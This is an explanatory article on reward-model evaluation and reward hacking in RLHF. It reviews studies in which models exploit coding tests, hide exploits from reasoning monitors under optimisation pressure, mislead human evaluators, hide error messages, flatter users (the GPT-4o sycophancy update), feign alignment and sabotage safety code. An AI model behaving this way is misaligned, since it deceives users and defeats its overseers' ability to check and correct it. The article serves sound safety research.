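A reward-model benchmark contains prompts with several responses, at least one of which is better than the others. The reward model scores the responses, and its accuracy is the share of cases in which it ranks the better one first. Measuring this accuracy takes far less work than training a policy, but *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) questions whether accuracy on a fixed set of preferences predicts how well a policy trained with the reward model will perform.

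Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested this with nine popular reward models. Each model scored 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one in a training pair, and another, picked at random by rank, became the rejected one. The researchers then used DPO to train one policy on each reward model's pairs. They put these nine policies and three unmodified models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

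The nine trained policies scored between 1172 and 1216, and the original model scored 1178. On the Elo scale that Chatbot Arena uses, people would prefer the best policy to the worst about 56% of the time. Four policies scored slightly below the original model, although the differences were within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

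RewardBench, the main benchmark at the time, was negatively correlated with the policies' human ratings. The best predictor was the reward model's accuracy on individual human choices in 16,038 Chatbot Arena comparisons. A reward model's ability to rank 20 language models correctly overall had almost no predictive value. Frick and colleagues report that their own benchmark had a correlation of 0.77 with the human ratings. Accuracy predicted the ratings better, with a correlation of up to 0.80, when they gave more weight to the kinds of prompt on which a reward model did worst. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

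With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics, so the best one probably looks better than it is. DPO trained the policies on a fixed set of the original model's responses, so the reward models never scored what the policies wrote later in training. The researchers note that other metrics may matter more for methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation.

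*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more reward models and two ways of using them. Most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts have one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%. For one of the two uses, the study had 113 reward models score 16 responses to each prompt in seven other benchmarks, and measured the quality of the top-scoring responses. This quality correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2.

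Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy by PPO with each of 17 reward models. The policy started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained by DPO. The policy did much worse when it and the reward model came from different base models, even if the reward model scored near the top of the benchmark. It also did worse when the two were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

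These PPO results are for the best checkpoint of each policy, so they leave out any decline after the peak. Two reward models could produce the same peak but very different declines after it. Developers therefore can't learn from this experiment how long they can train a policy against a reward model before performance falls.

### Agreement across prompts and choices within one

Correlations measured across many prompts can overstate how well a language-model judge ranks the responses to each prompt. Landesberg (2026) measured this effect in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the scores with reference labels supplied with the data.

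Over all the responses, the correlation between score and label was 0.47. Among responses to the same prompt, it was only 0.27. Most of the variation was between prompts, because some prompts had mostly good responses and others mostly bad ones. These differences accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation is therefore

r = r_between · √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within · √(0.26 × 0.19)

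where r_between is the correlation between the prompts' average scores and average labels, and r_within is the correlation after subtracting those averages. With r_within = 0.27, the second term is about 0.06. A judge that ranked the responses to each prompt at random, but got the prompts' averages as nearly right as GPT-5 did, would still have an overall correlation of 0.41.

Choosing the response that GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given. It found the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Ties were a large part of the problem, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two responses to the same prompt an identical score 66.5% of the time.

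Asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly worked much better. On 7,000 matched pairs, the share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 500 of the pairs, one response was deliberately bad, which raised both improvement figures. When GPT-5 compared pairs that it had scored as equal but whose labels differed, it almost always chose one response, and chose correctly 78.5% of the time. Evidently it could detect differences that its scores didn't record. Landesberg found that the improvement was less reliable when the choice was among four responses and the number of comparisons was limited.

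Those tests involved choosing from fixed sets of responses, without any training. Larger sets make the task harder. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests language models as judges of research agents, reports that they were worse at picking out the sound result when there were several flawed ones than when there was only one. Some of that drop is inevitable, since random guessing is right 50% of the time with one flawed alternative and 20% of the time with four. But the drop was largest when judges compared long records of how the agents had worked, which are also the hardest for people to check.

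### Outside judges and human spot checks

During a run, the developer can regularly have a judge that plays no part in training score a sample of the policy's responses. If the proxy reward and the judge's score both rise, the policy is probably improving. If the proxy reward rises while the judge's score falls, the policy is probably exploiting the proxy. If both fall, exploitation isn't a good explanation, and the developer should look for a fault in the training itself.

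This works only if the judge doesn't share the reward model's mistakes. Afrin and Shihab cite evidence that language models favour their own writing and that models from the same family have similar biases. Disagreement within an ensemble also fails to reveal errors that its members share. Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which a reward model's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. InfoRM's outlier index doesn't need a second judge, but it detects unusual responses, which may be good ones.

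An independent judge gradually stops being independent if the developer uses it to make decisions. Suppose a developer saves 20 equally good checkpoints and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. If measurement error in the average scores has a standard deviation of one point, the chosen checkpoint will look about 1.9 points better than it is. The developer needs a second judge, or a fresh set of prompts, to measure the chosen checkpoint's quality.

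People can check responses directly, but they need to check many of them to notice a gradual decline. Suppose people prefer the policy's answers to the reference policy's in 60% of comparisons at one checkpoint and 55% at a later one. A developer would need about 1,500 comparisons at each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level.

Finding a specific exploit requires fewer checks. If 1% of responses contain an exploit that people can recognise, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Checking the responses with the highest proxy rewards is more efficient, because exploits should be more common there. If all the exploits were in the top 5% of responses, one in five of those responses would contain one, and checking 14 of them would give the same 95% chance. But the developer would still need a random sample of all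 responses to estimate how common the exploit is overall.

### Changing the form and keeping the content

A rise in reward is easier to interpret if the developer knows which features of the answers caused it. Afrin and Shihab describe a method by Akter and others (2026) that separates the effect of exploitable features on a score from the effect of better content, by making controlled changes to answers and measuring how the score changes.

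Suppose a policy's average reward has risen by 2 points during training, and its answers now consist mostly of bulleted lists. The developer rewrites a sample of them as ordinary paragraphs, keeping every claim, and scores them again. If the average drops by 1.5 points, most of the gain came from the format. The developer can also reformat the original policy's answers as lists without adding any information. If their average reward rises by 1.5 points, the two tests agree.

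Such a test doesn't require a measure of true quality, but it relies on the rewriting leaving quality unchanged, which may not be true. For example, turning a set of instructions into one long paragraph makes them harder to follow, so the reward should fall somewhat. Preserving quality is even harder when shortening an answer, because the cuts may remove something useful. The developer also has to guess which features the policy is exploiting. A test of formatting would miss a policy that has learned to sound confident while making false claims.

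### Training a detector against a hacker

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a way to search for exploits without listing them first. It trains two networks against each other. The hacker is a policy that looks for responses with high proxy rewards, and the auditor learns to distinguish exploits from good responses. The auditor uses the reward model's internal features instead of the score, since both kinds of response can have a high reward.

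The auditor needs labelled examples, but some of the hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good. The method therefore uses the human comparisons to decide which ones to treat as exploits:

1. For a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, it calculates how the reward model's features change from the rejected response to the preferred one. This gives a local direction of preference.
2. It calculates how far the hacker's response exceeds the preferred response in proxy reward.
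3. It checks how closely the hacker's response follows the direction of preference.
4. It gives the response a high exploit score only if the response has a higher reward than the preferred one and departs from that direction.

The auditor then learns to group exploits together in its own set of features and to keep them apart from good responses.

These labels come from the same comparisons that trained the reward model, so the method, like InfoRM, works better on accidental errors than on biases the labellers share. If people tended to prefer longer answers, a response with even more padding would follow the direction of preference and look legitimate. A response that is better for a reason absent from the comparisons could look like an exploit.

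### Monitors that read the policy's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that exploits a test may write down its plan to do so, and a second language model can look for such plans in the reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used this method on models trained to write code. A monitor that read the reasoning detected exploits much better than one that saw only actions and output. The method worked even though the monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it monitored.

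They then tried using the monitor's judgement as part of the reward. With limited optimisation, the models performed better on the tasks and exploited the tests less. With more optimisation, the models kept exploiting the tests, but their reasoning no longer showed it, so the monitor failed to detect it.

The formula for the optimal policy shows how the same penalty can have both effects. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding task earns an average proxy reward of 0.6, and an exploit earns 1. The policy can exploit the test openly or keep its reasoning from revealing the exploit. The monitor detects 95% of open exploits and 5% of concealed ones, and never flags an honest attempt. Each detection subtracts 1 from the reward. Concealed exploits start out very rare.

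| Response | Average reward after penalties | Reference probability | Probability at λ = 0.1 | Probability at λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.60 | 90% | 99.6% | 7.2% |
| Open exploit | 0.05 | 9.99% | 0.05% | Almost 0 |
| Concealed exploit | 0.95 | 0.01% | 0.37% | 92.8% |

At λ = 0.1, the monitor works very well. Without it, the optimal policy would exploit the test openly about 86% of the time. At λ = 0.03, the policy exploits the test in 93% of cases, but the monitor flags only 4.6% of responses, down from 9.5% before training. A developer who relied on the number of warnings would think exploitation had become less common. The numbers are invented, but the pattern arises whenever a concealed exploit earns more than an honest attempt and optimisation is strong enough to find it.

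Baker and colleagues therefore advise against putting strong optimisation pressure on a model's reasoning, even if this means accepting some behaviour that a penalty could have removed. Developers can follow this advice by calculating the reward from the final answer alone and using the monitor only for observation. Training on the answer may still change the reasoning, since the same network writes both.

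Training against one monitor can also make a different monitor less accurate. A report on preliminary experiments, *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, tested language models used to detect misbehaviour and a probe used to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Training against a language-model monitor sometimes made the probe less accurate, and vice versa. The report recommends that developers treat a monitor as independent only if they have a specific reason, from theory or experiments, to expect it to keep working.

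Some warning signs may appear before a model exploits anything. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studies one by giving a model a programming task and a finished solution, without test results. The model has to judge whether the solution is correct and whether an incomplete set of tests would accept it, and work out how the solution might pass those tests despite being wrong. A model that does this well can distinguish doing the task from satisfying the evaluator. The paper treats this ability as a precursor of reward hacking and finds it stronger in models trained with RLHF, even when their visible hacking has partly decreased.

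A model's ability to see how a bad solution might pass a weak set of tests is a useful early warning but poor evidence of wrongdoing. Careful programmers have the same ability, and developers want models to have it so they can review code. It shows that a model could find an exploit, but the developer still needs evidence about whether the model would use one.

### Stopping, relabelling and penalising

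If a developer finds an exploit, the least risky response is to stop the run and return to an earlier checkpoint. This undoes the damage but leaves the flaw in the reward, so a new run may find the same exploit. How far back the developer goes also matters, because in Wolf's experiment the policies that continued training after overoptimising never recovered.

Relabelling corrects the reward itself, much like a round of iterated RLHF in which the new comparisons concentrate on the exploit. The equivalent for a coding task is to add tests that the exploit fails. Either change applies to every later response, but corrects only the exploits the developer has found.

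Penalizing detected exploits is quicker than training a new reward model, but it can do harm if exploits are rare. Suppose 1% of responses are exploits, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of honest responses. Out of 10,000 responses, it flags 95 exploits and 198 honest responses, so about two-thirds of the penalties fall on honest ones. Training may then steer the policy away from whatever those honest responses have in common. The penalty also gives the policy an incentive to conceal its exploits. A developer who uses one detector for the penalty should keep another for measurement, though training may affect both.

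### When exploiting tests leads to other misbehaviour

Learning to exploit a reward may also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that a model trained on apparently harmless shortcuts can learn a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task. They describe cases where the resulting misbehaviour survived later safety training.

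Anthropic's researchers tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat coding tests, either through extra training documents or through its prompt. One was to make a program exit with a success code before any tests had run. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks whose tests could be cheated in these ways.

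The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not directly rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The experiment shows that learning to cheat can lead to other misbehaviour, but the researchers had taught the model the exploits and selected vulnerable tasks, so the result doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

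Ordinary RLHF safety training fixed only part of the problem. After training on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, in which it worked through several steps with tools. A developer who had tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked. Reward models fail in a similar way on inputs unlike their training data.

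MacDiarmid and colleagues found three effective remedies. The first was to prevent the model from cheating. The second was to use a wider range of prompts in safety training, so that it covered more of the situations in which the model misbehaved. The third, inoculation prompting, did not stop the cheating but changed what the model learned from it.

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompt saying that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this setting. Without it, exploiting the tests goes against what the developer appears to want, and rewarding that seems to reinforce a general tendency to act against the developer's wishes. The instruction permits the exploit, so rewarding it doesn't reinforce that tendency. The developer removes the instruction before deploying the model.

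Inoculation prompting reduced the other misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model cheated on the training tasks more than 99% of the time. The method limits the wider effects of a known exploit but doesn't improve the proxy reward. The model is still rewarded for code that doesn't work, so a developer who wants working code also has to fix the tests.

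## When the human judgements are the flawed part

Ensembles, cautious scoring and limits on optimisation all keep the policy close to what the human comparisons support. This helps only if the comparisons favour the better answer on average. If people consistently prefer the worse of two answers, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will score the worse one higher.

Suppose 70% of labellers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits these preferences perfectly scores the wrong answer 0.85 higher. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the correct one by about 4,800. More comparisons or a larger ensemble would not help, because most labellers would still prefer the wrong answer.

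### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model better at convincing people that wrong answers are right. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote Python programs.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy on a reward model built from people's judgements of such arguments, and another on a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This rule imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

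They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, and paid them more for correct judgements. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. For each program, they had ten minutes and could run it on their own tests. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

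| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They tried at least as hard after RLHF as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on the programs afterwards. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

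A later check of this early result found serious problems with the training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reports that the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the policy. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage at all. Neither the policy nor the reward model could usually determine which answer was right, so training could reward little except persuasiveness.

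Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passages and used a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup.

In a further run, they kept the newer model and their other changes, but again gave the policy only the shortened passages and the reward model no passage text. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the lack of text accounts for most of the difference. But accuracy no longer fell as the proxy reward rose, so the original decline may also have depended on the older model.

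Wen told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full passage. They reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the other two policies, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. Wen's results therefore still show that people accept many wrong answers from a model trained to sound right, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

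### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Evaluators can also lack information. A person judging an AI agent may see only a log or summary of its work. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF rewards in this case. In their model, the evaluator sees an observation, forms a belief about what happened, and judges the work by its expected true reward under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns this expected reward exactly.

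For a policy π, let J(π) be the average true reward and J_obs(π) the average judged reward. Let E⁺(π) be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the work, counting underestimates as zero, and E⁻(π) the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates it. Then

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Suppose RLHF finds a policy that looks better than the truly best policy but is worse. The gap between its apparent and true reward is then larger than the best policy's. This gap equals E⁺, the average amount by which evaluators overestimate reward, minus E⁻, the average amount by which they underestimate it. The RLHF policy must therefore have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻ than the best policy. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, because the policy gives up true reward to make its work look better. Their theorem covers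 cases where the same events always produce the same observation.

Both failures appear in simplified versions of their examples, with invented numbers. An agent can try to install a program, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success. A success is worth 4, a failure with a visible error message is worth −1, and no attempt is worth 0. In the first version, the log reports every success, but the agent can hide error messages. A hidden failure is worth −3, because the user relies on a broken installation. When the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it tried nothing.

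In the second version, errors always appear in the log, but a success leaves it empty unless the agent requests a full log. The full log lowers the value of success to 3, because the user has to read it. The evaluator thinks there is only a 20% chance that an empty log means success.

| Version | Action | Average true reward | Average judged reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can hide errors | Install normally | 1.5 | 1.5 |
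| Agent can hide errors | Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 1.85 |
| Agent can hide errors | Do nothing | 0 | −0.3 |
| Success is silent | Install normally | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Success is silent | Install with full log | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Success is silent | Do nothing | 0 | 0.8 |

RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors in the first version and to produce needless logs in the second. A more suspicious evaluator would solve the first problem, because hiding errors no longer improves the agent's rating once the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above one in three. But no level of trust solves the second problem. If the evaluator puts the chance of a silent success above one in four, doing nothing looks best to them, and below that, the full log looks best.

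A developer who knew the evaluator's beliefs could build them into the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy settings where ordinary RLHF had failed, and the method found the best policy in three, one of them by luck. But even exact knowledge of the beliefs can leave the true reward undetermined. In the first version, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so the comparisons can't show whether people would value those two successes differently.

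### The GPT-4o update

User approval can mislead a developer, as happened with ChatGPT in 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

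The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

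The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the user results. Those results overlapped with the training signal, because OpenAI also looks at thumbs ratings in its user trials. If users rate flattery highly, more flattery raises both the proxy reward and the trial score.

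By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. The testers' unease was only a vague warning, but it was useful because it came from a different source than the ratings.

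### What comparisons can't reveal

In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) tries to calculate how much outside information a developer needs. In the model, prompts arrive at random, and the feedback may mislead on an unknown fraction α of them, called the hard prompts. There are two possible worlds, whose true rewards differ only on the hard prompts. Labellers favour the truly better answer with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. The developer has to work out which world is real, and choosing the wrong policy lowers average true reward by γ.

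The proof measures how different the labels look in the two worlds. Each label on a hard prompt adds at most κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε) to the KL divergence between them, or about 8ε² when ε is small. Other labels add nothing, so n labels on randomly drawn prompts give a divergence of at most nακ. A standard inequality says that any method of telling the worlds apart then fails with probability at least ¼ · exp(−nακ). Gaikwad concludes that the loss in the worse case is at least

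(γ/4) · exp(−nακ)

Now suppose an outside source flags the hard prompts. The developer can ignore the rest, label T flagged prompts and go with the majority label, which is wrong with probability at most exp(−2Tε²). Taking T = log(γ/η)/(2ε²) is enough to reduce the expected loss to η, and requires drawing about T/α prompts.

If α = 5% and ε = 0.1, a developer who wants to reduce the loss to 1% of γ needs at least about 790 labels without the flag. With it, the developer needs about 230 labels, from about 4,600 prompts. The flag saves labels, especially when hard prompts are rare. But the bounds don't show that the problem is intractable without the flag, because the minimum loss without it also shrinks exponentially as labels accumulate.

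Another, more basic flaw is that the proof treats each label as showing whether the labeller chose the truly better answer, which the developer can't observe. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer answer A on a hard prompt. Either A is better and most labellers are right, or B is better and most are wrong. As Gaikwad defines them, the labels are the same in both worlds, so they add nothing to the KL divergence.

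With the definitions as written, the expected loss in the worse world is at least γ/2 however many labels the developer collects. Flagging suspect labels doesn't help by itself, because the developer still doesn't know whether to reverse them. If experts also established the right answers to the 230 flagged prompts, the developer could compare the labels with those answers, and the majority test would work. Afrin and Shihab's result on shared errors in ensembles also implies a need for outside evidence about quality.

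The two-worlds model also assumes that ε is constant, that the set of hard prompts is fixed, and that labels on all other prompts are no better than random. Gaikwad describes the paper as a working paper open to revision, and it outlines experiments but gives no results. The paper's argument for outside information is sound, but its formulas can't be relied on to estimate how much of that information a developer needs.

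### Feedback after the consequences

One way to supply outside information is to let people see how an answer turned out before they rate it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studies chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. People who rate the advice immediately have to predict whether it will work, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. For example, a customer who wants 8K resolution gives a good rating when the chatbot falsely claims that a television has it, but would rate the same conversation badly after unpacking the television.

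Waiting for real consequences is slow and can harm people, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has four steps:

1. The chatbot advises a real or simulated user.
2. The user decides what to do.
3. A second model, called the world model, simulates the outcome without relying on what the chatbot claimed.
4. The evaluator rates the conversation in light of that outcome.

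The third step removes the chatbot's incentive to mislead. The world model may still make mistakes, but the chatbot can't cause them by exaggerating.

In the shopping experiment, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer could not. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product failed to meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 gave 0.8. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model served as both the customer and the world model, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons.

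Liang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot with PPO on each kind of feedback. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero, so customers would have been better off buying nothing. With hindsight feedback, both rose, and utility ended above zero. They also report that hindsight training improved both measures in a study with human participants.

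A simulation can easily show whether a product has a feature, but advice about a career or a medical treatment may take years to prove right or wrong. A world model that reproduces people's misconceptions would also simulate outcomes that confirm them. Finally, hindsight reveals only the consequences someone thinks to simulate.

### Helping the evaluator with critiques

Debate can also help an evaluator spot errors. One model answers a question, another argues against the answer, and both try to convince a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, replaced the human evaluator and stayed fixed throughout training. The policy was a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash.

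The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each answer. If it accepted the answer in six of them, the answerer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers trained one network for both roles. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a comparison run where they trained directly on correctness.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. When debate added a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it and 77.3% with training on correctness, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last of these. The steadier accuracy matters more than the two-point gain,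 because a developer who can't check answers doesn't know when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by disabling its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. A critique alone then gave less protection, but adding a rebuttal from the answerer brought accuracy nearly back to the level of debate with the normal judge. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions, as in ordinary RLHF, than when it assessed a single solution.

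Debate can fail if the critic also learns to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote at great length and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic often quibbled over the wording of problems, and it invented quotations when facing the weakened judge. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, the likely default is that the judge gets exploited. They also cite concurrent work by Wells and others in which debate training raised accuracy but the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

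All these judges were language models, and the problems had definite answers. Evidence from human judges is mixed. Kenton and colleagues cite experiments by Parrish and others (2022) in which short debates didn't significantly improve people's accuracy on reading questions. Michael and others (2023) found that debate helped when skilled people argued the two sides, but not when GPT-4 did.
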